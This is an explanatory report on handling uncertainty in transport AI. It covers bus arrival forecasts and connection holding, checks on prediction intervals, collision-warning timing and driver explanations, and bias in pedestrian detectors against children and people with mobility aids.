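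The ranking of the displays is less certain. Wu and colleagues fitted their own model and averaged over all trials, not just the last. The 60% sentence came first in two scenarios, and the 85% sentence, which had done worst in the original analysis, came first in the third. The 50-dot plot came fourth out of ten in two scenarios and eighth in the other. The original ranking may be more relevant to commuters, who have time to learn a display, and the new one to people who use the app occasionally. This evidence alone isn't enough for a transit agency to choose dots over a well-worded sentence.

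The experiment may also have underestimated the value of showing uncertainty. Using the display perfectly would have added 4 to 28 cents to a participant's pay over 40 trials, so people had little reason to study it. Every forecast distribution also had a different average, so an ideal decision-maker could work out the whole distribution from the single predicted minute. Passengers at a real stop can't do this, because two buses with the same predicted minute may have very different spreads.

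Wu and colleagues also separated two reasons for poor choices. People may fail to get information from a display, or they may get it and still choose a poor time. Participants generally obtained more than 60% of the useful information, except those shown a single minute in the festival scenario, who obtained 47%. Much of the remaining loss came from how participants used the information. People with the interval plot had the most trouble using it to choose well, while those with the cumulative curve did this consistently well.

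This finding supports giving passengers more help deciding when to leave, for instance by marking a recommended time. Kay and colleagues had decided against that, partly because the app would need to know the passenger's plans and walking time. They also cited an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc on salting icy roads, in which people given probabilities made better decisions than people told the best action. People may stop following advice after a few precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

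An app could reduce both problems by asking passengers how bad it would be to miss this bus, marking the resulting time on the dots, and letting them move it. The experiments did not test this combination and used simulated buses, so an agency that tries it should measure how often its passengers miss their buses and how long they wait.

### Holding a bus for a connection

Bus drivers face a similar choice when a connecting bus is late. Suppose the invented forecast above is for the connecting bus, which still hasn't arrived at minute 9, when the driver is due to leave. Forty of the 50 possible arrivals remain, and they are 2.9 minutes away on average. With 20 people on board, holding the bus would add 58 passenger-minutes of delay. If each person who misses the connection has to wait another 15 minutes, holding saves 45 passenger-minutes when three people want to change buses and 75 when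 five do, so the driver should wait for five people but not for three.

A driver who knew only the original prediction of 11 minutes would expect to wait 2 minutes, adding 40 passenger-minutes of delay, and so would wrongly hold the bus for three people. A fuller calculation would include passengers at later stops, who may outnumber everybody else.

*Short-term bus travel time prediction for transfer synchronization with intelligent uncertainty handling* (Petersen, Parslov and Rodrigues, 2021) studies a real connection between two express bus lines, the 300S and 200S, in suburban Copenhagen. Smart cards recorded more than 1,100 transfers from the 300S to the 200S in October 2020, although only about 30% of passengers use these cards. People who miss the connection arrive about 15 minutes later on average. Drivers decide for themselves whether to wait, without knowing how uncertain the other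 bus's arrival is.

Petersen and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast the travel time between each pair of stops, along with its uncertainty. They drew random samples from these forecasts and added them up along the route to get a distribution of each bus's arrival time at the transfer stop. Subtracting one bus's travel time from the other's gives a distribution of how long one bus would have to wait for the other. The tool assigns 80% of this wait to a train station a few stops earlier on the 200S, where the waiting bus can pick up more passengers, and 20% to the transfer stop.

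The researchers applied the method to two weeks of records covering 446 scheduled connections. The actual average delay added at the transfer stop was 81 seconds when the connection was kept and 48 seconds when it was broken. In the simulation, the average delay fell to 32 seconds.

Much of that improvement comes from moving the wait to the train station. The researchers chose the 80/20 split arbitrarily and assumed that drivers would do exactly what the tool proposed. They also kept each connection's original label of "kept" or "broken", so the comparison does not show how many passengers would have made their connection. A driver who never waited at the transfer stop would add even less delay there, but would leave people behind. Petersen and colleagues would like drivers to try the system, and a trial should count successful transfers as well as seconds of delay.

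### Checking the prediction intervals

All these calculations depend on accurate forecast probabilities. To check the probabilities, an agency can record each forecast's route, time, prediction interval and how many minutes ahead it was made, then add the bus's actual arrival time. Coverage is the share of buses that arrive within their prediction intervals.

Petersen and colleagues did this for the whole 300S route with two types of neural network and a Kalman filter, an older statistical method that updates its estimate with each new measurement. The table shows how often their 90% intervals contained the true travel time. The typical error is the root-mean-square error of the single predicted time.

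| Model | Coverage, 15 minutes ahead | 30 minutes ahead | 45 minutes ahead | Average width, 30 minutes ahead | Typical error, 30 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression network | 89% | 86% | 86% | 8.3 min | 165 s |
| Bayesian network | 86% | 65% | 64% | 5.1 min | 179 s |
| Kalman filter | 75% | 80% | 84% | 7.4 min | 177 s |

The Bayesian network and the Kalman filter had almost the same typical error when predicting arrivals thirty minutes ahead, but the coverage of their prediction intervals differed by 15 percentage points. The Bayesian network's narrower intervals look more precise, but about one journey in three fell outside them.

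Rodriguez-Deniz and Villani (2021), in *Robust Real-Time Delay Predictions in a Network of High-Frequency Urban Buses*, found a similar mismatch at one stop in Stockholm. Of seven models, the one with the smallest average error, 41 seconds, simply predicted that a bus's latest delay would continue. It ranked second to last on a score that rewards giving a high probability to what happened. The model that ranked first on that score had an average error of 42 seconds, so an agency comparing only average errors would have chosen the wrong model for passengers who need to know their risk.

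The Copenhagen figures cover a single line and do not separate times of day, although extreme delays were more likely between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., according to Rodriguez-Deniz and Villani. Suppose 70% of an agency's forecasts are for quiet periods, with 97% coverage, and 30% are for the rush hour, with 74% coverage. Overall coverage would look perfect at 90%, but about one in four rush-hour buses would arrive outside the predicted range. The agency should calculate coverage separately for each route, time of day and forecast horizon.

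If a group has only 100 independent forecasts and the true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage will usually fall between 84% and 96%. Repeated forecasts for the same bus are not independent, and neither are forecasts for buses in the same traffic jam, so the agency needs data from many days.

It should also count early and late buses separately. If a 90% interval leaves equal chances on both sides, about 5% of buses should come before it starts and 5% after it ends. If all the errors are early, the interval can still cover 90% of buses, but 10% will come before it starts, and twice as many passengers as expected can miss their bus. Buses that never arrive must also count as failures, because they have no arrival time and would otherwise be left out of the check. A OneBusAway user described watching other buses go past while their own stayed "perpetually 9 minutes away".

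Sun, Spall and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-time Bus Travel Time Prediction and Reliability Quantification* that most prediction methods still give only one expected travel time. Their model estimates the travel time from a bus's current position to any later stop, with uncertainty bounds. They tested it on public data from Gainesville, Florida, and report narrower bounds than those of the methods they compared it with. As the Copenhagen results show, narrower bounds are better only if they still contain the actual travel time as often as intended. Buyers should also ask what a range describes, because a confidence interval for an average is different from a prediction interval for one bus, as Kay and colleagues point out.

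Sun and colleagues used timetables and live vehicle positions in a standard format that many agencies publish. If an agency also publishes its prediction intervals, a passenger group could use this data to check how often buses arrive within them, without asking the supplier for access to the model.

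## Warnings and explanations for drivers

A driver who gets a collision warning may have three seconds to respond, while bus passengers can take a minute to study a forecast. The warning has to come early enough for the driver to brake or steer. When a car brakes or steers by itself, the people in it also want to know what it is doing and why. The same speaker or dashboard screen can deliver both warnings and explanations, but an explanation may take too long to work as a warning.

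### From a predicted collision to an alert

Software can decide when to warn a driver by estimating the time to collision. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, defines this in its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) as the time left before the car strikes a target if both keep their current speeds. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away has 3 seconds.

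The driver has to react and then brake. With a reaction time r, a closing speed v and a braking rate a, the car covers v × r metres before it starts to slow and another v²/(2a) while braking. Dividing the total by v gives the latest useful moment for an alert:

minimum time to collision = r + v/(2a).

If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the warning must come at least 2.9 seconds before the predicted collision at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, but only 2.2 seconds before it at 10. A driver looking at a phone who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 3.9 seconds at the higher speed. A fixed threshold will therefore be too late for some drivers or unnecessarily early for others.

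Warning drivers earlier produces more false alerts, because most drivers who are 4 seconds from a collision are about to brake anyway. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 approaches to a slower vehicle, five of which would end in a collision without a warning.

| Time to collision at the alert | Drivers who have not yet braked or steered | Collisions without a warning | False discovery rate |
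|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2,000 | 5 | 99.8% |
| 4 seconds | 400 | 5 | 98.8% |
| 3 seconds | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 2 seconds | 20 | 5 | 75% |

The 2-second alert has the fewest false alarms but comes too late to stop a car closing at 20 metres per second. Suppose the 3-second alert prevents three of the five collisions and the 4-second alert prevents four. Warning a second earlier then prevents one more collision but causes 300 more false alarms. A collision is easily 300 times as bad as an unnecessary beep, so the earlier alert is better as long as drivers leave the warning on and respond to it.

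Time to collision is also calculated as if both speeds will stay the same, an assumption that becomes less reliable further ahead because the vehicle in front may turn off or speed up. If a car follows closely at the same speed as the vehicle in front, time to collision has no value because the gap is not shrinking, but the driver would have very little time to react if that vehicle braked.

Lane departure warnings use a similar calculation, dividing the distance from the tyre to the lane edge by the car's sideways speed. Euro NCAP uses a range of sideways speeds from 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second in its tests. A tyre half a metre from the line reaches it in 2.5 seconds at the lowest speed and 0.8 seconds at the highest. Drivers often cross lines on purpose, so some cars have driver intention monitoring, which is designed to distinguish deliberate crossings from accidental ones and suppresses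 unwanted warnings.

### Nuisance warnings in European safety tests

Drivers who find a warning annoying may switch it off. In the example above, suppose that 5% of drivers switch off the 3-second warning and 30% switch off the 4-second one, and that these drivers are as likely to crash as everyone else. The 3-second warning then prevents 2.85 collisions and the 4-second warning 2.8, so the earlier warning no longer prevents more collisions. A carmaker choosing a threshold needs to know how many drivers switch each warning off, which it can't learn from complaints alone.

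Euro NCAP made several of its 2026 changes to safety tests in response to consumer feedback, including complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. It now assesses driver assistance in real-world driving as well as on the test track.

In the lane tests that involve only one vehicle, 5 of the 15 points are for driver acceptance. Two are for how the car's steering corrections behave, including how much force a driver needs to override them. The other three are for linking the system to a monitor of the driver's state, so that the car can respond sooner when the driver is inattentive and later when the driver is alert. Adjusting the threshold this way is better than using one compromise setting, because a distracted driver needs more time and is less likely to brake unprompted. However, it depends on the monitor, which may miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking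 about something else.

Carmakers also can't earn points in the test by including an extremely early setting for lane departure warnings that few drivers would choose. If drivers can adjust the timing of the warning, testers use the middle setting, or the next poorer one if there is no exact middle.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires the car to display the speed limit and give a visual warning when the driver exceeds it, either by flashing the displayed sign or by showing a signal next to it. Both functions must be on at the start of every journey. Drivers may switch them off, but not with a single brief press of a button. These rules prevent accidental deactivation and protect people who forget to switch a warning back on, but they don't make the warning more accurate.

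A display that wrongly shows 50 km/h on an 80 km/h road will warn a driver who is obeying the law. To earn points for accuracy by distance, the display must be correct for more than 80% of a test drive of at least 2,000 km in three to five countries. On a 2,000 km drive, it could show the wrong limit for almost 400 km and still qualify. Urban roads make up only 5% to 10% of the route in each country, so a display that was wrong only on urban roads, but on every kilometre of them, would still score at least 90%. A second measure counts how many changes of limit the car identifies correctly, which probably gives towns more weight.

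The protocol is more cautious about audible warnings. Some cars have a function that holds the speed at the limit. If it fails, the car must sound a warning, unless the function applies the brakes to control the speed. No sound is needed when the driver deliberately accelerates past the limit, because the driver already knows the car is exceeding it.

### "How" and "why" messages in a simulator

Research on explanations for drivers often starts from a Stanford University experiment. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before it braked, three groups of students heard a recorded voice. One group heard a "how" message describing the action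 ("Car is braking"), another heard a "why" message giving the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and the third heard both combined ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

Students who heard only the "how" message drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages drove best, running over it 1.06 times, but reported the most negative feelings. Students liked the "why" message best, but hearing it made no difference to their driving compared with hearing no message. A carmaker that chose its messages by asking customers which they liked would therefore have picked one that did not improve safety in this test.

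Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave the work to the car, so they steered less carefully. They also suggest that the combined message made drivers anxious because it gave them too much to process. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the drivers' sense of responsibility or their mental workload.

The driving result is also less certain than its later influence suggests. The researchers compared six measures, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions (p ≈ 0.011). If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about 6% of the time. The emotion scores are hard to check because the paper states that higher scores are more positive but describes the group with the highest score as the least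 positive. Each group had only 16 people, all aged 18 to 27.

The paper recommends the combined message in critical situations and the "why" message in others. The evidence better supports a narrower rule that a car should not announce an action without giving the reason. Drivers can already feel the car braking, so the message "Car is braking" adds little.

### When the explanation is wrong

Koo's messages were always correct, but a real car may misidentify what it is braking for. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of such errors on 232 people who watched simulated drives online. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, and the car drove identically in all three. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and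 the third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

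Wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, although the driving had not changed. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the car described a wrong action that would have caused a crash if carried out.

This surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but the reaction may be sensible. If the explanation comes from the same software that steers the car, calling a pedestrian a cyclist suggests that the car has misidentified what is on the road. If separate software writes the explanations, the mistake may be unrelated to the driving. People in the car can't tell which is the case. The researchers consider showing separate indicators for the driving and explanation systems, but warn that this could mislead people if the two are connected.

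The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Two-thirds of the videos contained a wrong explanation, far more than anyone would accept in a car on sale, and participants saw each scene in three versions, which made the errors easy to notice. The participants averaged 23.6 years old and did not drive during the experiment. They rated the accuracy of the explanation as more important to their decision than the car's driving ability, but the car drove well in every video, so its driving gave them no reason to prefer one video to another.

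The study also had no version without an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether an explanation that is usually right is better than none. The formula for alert thresholds applies here too. If giving a wrong reason is four times as bad as omitting a correct one, the car should give a reason only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct. A vaguer message could help below that level. For example, "Braking, someone is crossing" would be true for both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and the driver would respond the same way to either.

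Errors that people don't notice may be more dangerous than those that annoy them. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which non-experts failed to notice wrong explanations and believed the system. Participants in their own study were watching the road and could compare the explanations with what they saw. Someone who has looked away while the car drives itself is less likely to notice a mistake.

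### Answering people's own questions

Both experiments tested explanations that the researchers had written. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, first asked what people wanted to know. They showed 17 people six half-minute videos from inside a car and told them that it was driving itself. Participants could type questions to the car after each video, and they asked more than 300 in total. A hidden researcher typed the replies.

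| Subject of the question | Share |
|---|---|
| Dealing with an incident, such as checking for injuries or damage | 23.9% |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% |
| Whether the participant had understood the event correctly | 18.5% |
| Challenges to the car's decision | 18.5% |
| The car's condition and surroundings | 15.5% |

Participants seldom asked "why not?" explicitly, but many of their challenges called for a contrastive explanation, such as why the car had moved forward when another car was in front of it. They also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main question. Four of the six videos showed a crash or near-crash, which probably increased the number of questions about injuries and damage. The videos without an incident prompted few or no questions.

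In a second study, 83 other people watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes and then took a quiz about what had happened. One group got no explanation. Another read an account from the car's point of view, a third could ask a language model questions, and a fourth had both.

The median quiz score was 56.7 with no explanation and 58.3 when people only got answers to their questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median was 65.1 with the written account, whether or not people could also ask questions. Molaei and colleagues favour combining the two, but the written account seems to have produced nearly all of the improvement in understanding the event. The combined group also had a slightly higher median score on a general test of AI knowledge than the group with no explanation (68 against 64), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

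People who could ask anything did not always ask questions that would help them understand the event. Only 42% of questions in the answers-only group were about the scene they had just watched, compared with 29% in the group that also had the written account. The language model answered about 95% of questions about the scene correctly, and it had expert notes for these. Its accuracy on other questions was 61% in the answers-only group and 48% in the group with the written account. The study took place in 2023 and used a version of GPT-3, and current models would probably do better.

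The researchers based both the quiz and the written account on the same expert notes, so the quiz favoured the written account. A higher score therefore shows that people remembered what they had read, but not necessarily that they could predict what the car would do next. The statistical tests also appear to cover only 74 of the 83 participants.

The videos came from a study of human drivers, so some of the car's answers were odd. In one, the car said it nearly crashed because its attention was on communication. Participants' questions about such answers may differ from what they would ask a real car. Participants also sat in a laboratory as passengers and could not take over, so the study gives no evidence that drivers should chat with a car while supervising it.

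### Expert ratings of what people need

Carmakers also have to provide explanations for people who never ride in the car. *Stakeholder-Oriented Explainability Requirements for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (Liu, Bairy and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering body SAE International, identifies the groups involved and rates their needs for explanations. It adapts IEEE 7001, a general standard on transparency in autonomous systems, to driving. It covers why each group needs explanations and what form these should take. The needs vary between development, validation and use on the road. Carmakers now release new versions more quickly, which brings more groups into the process.

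The researchers produced the ratings through their own structured analysis, then checked the results in interviews with experts from industry and academia. None of the ratings is therefore based on a measured effect, such as fewer lane departures or faster braking.

Experts can reasonably judge who needs a record of the car's decisions, since an engineer validating a new version can say what information is missing. Their judgement is a weaker guide to what helps a driver in an emergency. Drivers in Koo's simulator preferred a message that did not improve their driving, and experts have to guess both what drivers prefer and how a message affects their driving. A high rating for drivers in Liu and colleagues' analysis would justify testing an explanation in a simulator, but not putting it in a car.

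### Before, during and after the drive

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews earlier studies and concludes that people do not always need explanations while travelling. The studies suggest that people prefer them in risky situations and just before the car acts. Drivers may need an alert when automation starts, conditions change substantially, a sensor fails or they have to take over.

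Lionel Robert, one of Molaei's co-authors, told DBusiness that explanations build trust only if they come before the action, and that later ones "don't seem to do much" (*Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*). Yet in his study with Molaei, written accounts given after the event improved people's quiz scores. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation after a drive may help someone understand what the car did without making them trust it more.

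In an emergency, there is little time to tell a driver anything. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds. In the earlier calculation, an attentive driver closing at 20 metres per second needed a warning 2.9 seconds before the collision. A driver who reacted only after hearing the whole sentence would need it to start 5.7 seconds before the collision. In the invented table, warning at 6 seconds instead of 3 produces 20 times as many alerts, nearly all of them false. A tone or a word or two should therefore come first, and the reason can follow once the car has slowed.

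In Koo's simulator, the car braked for the driver, so a longer message did less harm than it would have if the driver had needed to brake. The combined message may suit a car that is already handling the hazard, but it is a poor choice for a takeover request, where the driver first needs to know what to do.

Drivers should learn about the system before the drive, when they have time to read. This includes its limits, such as the conditions in which the cameras work badly, as well as what each sound means and how to change the timing of a warning. Almost a quarter of the questions in Molaei's first study were about what the car could do and how it worked, and few of those need an answer while driving. Questions about blame, damage or other possible actions can wait until the car has stopped, provided it has recorded what its sensors detected and what it did.

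Conversational explanations need particular care because a driver's question can contain a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked a model that interprets images about five traffic scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly, but failed when the question described something that was not happening. Someone who has just looked up from a phone could easily ask such a question, such as why the car is turning left when it is turning right. A driver supervising the car would have to check the answer against the road while watching for hazards. Before allowing these conversations while driving, a carmaker should measure how quickly drivers brake and how well they keep their lane while talking to the car.

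## Detection and travel information for pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people

Pedestrians and cyclists depend on detection software in cars, buses and traffic signals but never see its output, whereas a driver may be able to ask a car why it braked. Their first need is to be detected, because an explanation is no use to someone the software has missed. They can't find out beforehand that a detector works badly for people like them, so developers and road authorities have to test it for them.

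Disabled people also use prediction tools themselves, to plan journeys or to work in traffic management. They need output in a form they can read and data recent enough to rely on.

### What an average detection rate hides

Suppose a detector finds 97% of the pedestrians in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and 77% of everyone else. Its overall detection rate is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%.

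Out of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 27 of the 900 in the larger group (3%) and 23 of the 100 in the smaller one (23%). It is nearly eight times as likely to miss someone in the smaller group, even though its overall detection rate of 95% looks good.

The smaller a group is, the less its detection rate affects the overall average. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector that missed all of them but found 96% of everyone else would still score 95%. Separate rates for each group would reveal the problem, but testers can calculate them only if the test images identify who belongs to each group. According to *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022), most popular collections of pedestrian images contain too few vulnerable people and do not label them separately.

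### Audits by age, sex and skin tone

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and sex labels to an existing set of photographs. All 24 leading detectors he tested missed children more often than adults.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a larger audit of eight deep-learning detectors. It used 8,311 street images from four datasets, all filmed from vehicles. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's apparent age and sex, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The one American dataset already had skin-tone labels. A pedestrian counted as found if the detector's box and the labelled box shared more than half of their combined area. The table shows the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over the eight detectors.

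| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults. Even Cascade R-CNN, which missed the fewest adults, missed 26.6% of children, about five times its 5.1% miss rate for adults.

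The small average difference for skin tone is a little misleading because opposite errors largely cancelled out. Three of the eight detectors missed significantly more people with lighter skin. Three others missed more people with darker skin, although those differences were not significant.

Children take up fewer pixels in an image, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small. This probably explains part of the gap. Someone in a wheelchair also looks shorter than someone standing, but the audit had no disability labels because the researchers considered disability too hard to identify consistently from a vehicle's camera.

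The audit had only 591 labels for children, compared with 19,524 for adults, and its night-time figure for children comes from about 70 of those labels. When Li and colleagues cut the number of adults in the test to a fifth, the gap remained, so the surplus of adults did not cause it. But removing adults does not make the estimate for children more precise. The audit also tested published research models on single images. A car on the road films continuously, so its software may detect a child it missed a moment earlier, though perhaps with less time left to brake.

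### People using wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested seven detectors on people with mobility aids. They filmed volunteers in a car park in Montreal from a 4-metre pole and labelled more than 28,000 images. Their main measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more of the people in a category, makes fewer false detections and draws its boxes more accurately. These are the scores for some of the categories:

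| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| All nine categories | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| Person with a cane | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Person propelling their own wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 |

Faster R-CNN scored 18 points higher than YOLOX for people walking with a walker, but 10 points lower for people propelling their own wheelchairs. A city comparing only the overall scores would have no reason to prefer either detector.

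Both detectors scored very badly on people with canes. A cane is thin and hard to see, and the detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians. This confusion would do no harm in a car that brakes for any person. It would be a serious failure at a crossing that gives slow walkers more time, because cane users would not get the extra time.

The high scores for wheelchair users are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The researchers had only three wheelchairs and filmed everything on one day, so the same equipment appeared in training and testing. The volunteers were graduate students who didn't use mobility aids in daily life, and they may have moved differently from people who do. YOLOX also scored 56 for people in full view but only 13 for those partly hidden, as people often are on a busy street.

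Wheelchairs vary much more than three examples can show. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 test images labelled with the type of chair, including whether it was manual or powered. Earlier datasets recorded only that a wheelchair was present. The models they tested did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. Identifying the type of chair would help an automated taxi prepare for a passenger, but a car approaching a crossing only needs to detect that somebody is there.

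### What a lower threshold can fix

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured how the share of missed pedestrians changes with a detector's confidence threshold, using 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. The table shows the share missed by two of the eight detectors tested.

| Confidence threshold | ALFNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
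| 0.25 | 34.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 60.6% | 10.8% |

The detectors also missed people more often when their legs were parallel, their elbows were straight or they were side-on to the camera. The side-on misses are worrying because people crossing the road are usually side-on to an approaching car. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body, which is a problem for anyone stepping out from between parked cars. Cascade R-CNN had the fewest misses and the smallest differences by posture. But in Li's audit, the same type of detector had a larger gap between adults and children than ALFNet did, so a detector that treats postures more evenly may still miss children more often than adults.

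A threshold of 0 misses the fewest people, but it would be useless in a vehicle that brakes by itself, because the software would also react to bins, posters and shadows. Braking unnecessarily can injure standing bus passengers or cause a rear-end crash. The invented figures below are for a bus that meets 1,000 people on foot and 50 wheelchair users in its path.

| Threshold | People on foot missed | Wheelchair users missed | False stops |
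|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 19 more people but causes 80 more false stops, about four for each extra person found. Lowering it again to 0.1 finds another 11 people but causes 800 more false stops, about 73 for each. If missing someone is 50 times as bad as a false stop, the bus company should choose 0.3.

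Only one of those last 11 people is a wheelchair user. The other seven wheelchair users have scores as low as those of bins and railings, so no practical threshold will separate them from those objects. The developer needs more training images of wheelchair users like these, or another kind of sensor. Setting a lower threshold just for wheelchair users wouldn't help, because the software would first have to recognise them. But the company could lower the threshold near a hospital or school, where a doubtful shape is more likely to be a person whom the detector tends to miss.

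Developers can find out which remedy they need by checking the scores of the people the detector missed. Lowering the threshold will find people who scored just below the old one, but it will not correct a confusion between categories, such as the one reported in *DROW* (2016). That laser-based detector, trained mostly on wheelchairs, located walking frames well but often misclassified them as wheelchairs. Its developers concluded that it needed more training examples of walking frames. For a child who is only a few pixels tall, more training images may help little, and a sharper camera would be the more direct remedy.

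### Braking tests with real cars

Crash records and track tests measure the performance of whole cars, including their sensors and brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. But according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, IIHS found a negligible effect on dark roads, so people who walk home along them after a late shift get little of this benefit.

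IIHS also tested three 2023 models at 25 mph with a dummy in different outfits, and concluded that reflective clothing, which helps human drivers notice pedestrians, may hide them from some systems. The fault is avoidable, since one of the three cars, a Subaru, stopped without hitting the dummy in every trial but one, and slowed by more than 80% in that one, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025).

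Carrier Management reports that cars tested by the motoring organisation AAA avoided a pedestrian target in 60% of night-time cases in 2025, compared with none in 2019. The AASHTO Journal notes that AAA tested only four vehicles, and results with high-visibility clothing were mixed. The target was a robotic adult on foot, so the 60% figure may not apply to children or wheelchair users.

*Simulation Study Revealed That Crash Frequency was Reduced* (2025), a U.S. Department of Transportation summary of a German simulation, reports that automatic braking reduced the frequency of crashes with cyclists by up to 88% in one scenario and up to 94% in another. One of the two scenarios involved a cyclist suddenly appearing from behind an obstruction at a junction without signals. These are the simulation's best results, and they show how much braking might help once a car has detected a cyclist. Track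 tests would be needed to show whether real sensors detect a cyclist with a trailer, a child on a small bike or someone on a handcycle as reliably as a standard bicycle.

### Crossings that allow more time

A signal-controlled crossing that detects a slow walker can give them more time. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second crosses a 12-metre road in 10 seconds, but someone walking at half that speed needs 20. If traffic gets a green light after 12 seconds, the slower person still has almost 5 metres to go.

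Software can extend the crossing time either by recognising a slow walker at the kerb and planning a longer phase, or by tracking everyone on the crossing and holding the traffic until they have left. Recognising people at the kerb gives drivers and other signals more notice, but it depends on distinguishing cane users from other pedestrians, which the Montreal detectors did badly. It would also miss people who walk slowly without a visible aid. Tracking people on the crossing avoids both problems because the software only has to detect whether somebody is still in the road.

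*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) is about using heat-sensing cameras at traffic lights. These cameras can work in the dark and rarely show a recognisable face. The paper reports that there is little suitable training data. One dataset has more than 17,000 images of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but all were taken indoors, in places such as hospitals. Another has 5,819 images.

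A crossing can have a low alert threshold because extending the crossing time unnecessarily only makes drivers wait. If leaving someone in the road is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary extension, the threshold formula gives about 0.01. An authority should also set a standard time that suits most slow walkers and allow the software only to lengthen it, so that anyone it misses is no worse off than before. Software that shortens the time when it detects no slow walkers would endanger any it missed.

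People at the crossing can't see the software's decision until the lights change, so they need their own way to override it, such as a button that requests more time. To check whether the system works, the authority should count how many people are still in the road when traffic gets a green light, with separate figures for wheelchair users, people with walking aids and others.

### What pedestrians and cyclists asked for

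The EU-funded AITHENA project asked people to imagine being a pedestrian or cyclist and rate the importance of three kinds of information about nearby self-driving vehicles. Beemelmanns, Doncel and colleagues (2024) analysed 340 valid responses in *D1.2 User group needs report and technical use case definition*. People rated knowing how the vehicles make decisions, such as whether to stop, as most important, and 30% called it extremely important. Knowing when a human driver was taking control ranked second, and knowing that a self-driving vehicle was nearby ranked third.

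The questionnaire did not include "whether the vehicle has detected me" as an option, although this may be what a person at the kerb most needs to know. It also excluded anyone under 18, so it has no answers from children, the group that detectors missed most in Li's audit. Respondents rated what they would want in an imagined situation, and people deciding whether to step out may not have time to use an explanation of a vehicle's decision.

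AITHENA also planned a pedestrian detection system. When its sensors disagree and the software can't resolve the conflict, the system alerts the person in the vehicle, who can take control or switch to a safe mode. This is sensible in an emergency because that person can act on the warning. However, the plan lists system users, developers, researchers and regulators as its target groups, but not pedestrians, and the system doesn't provide what pedestrians mainly asked for in the survey.

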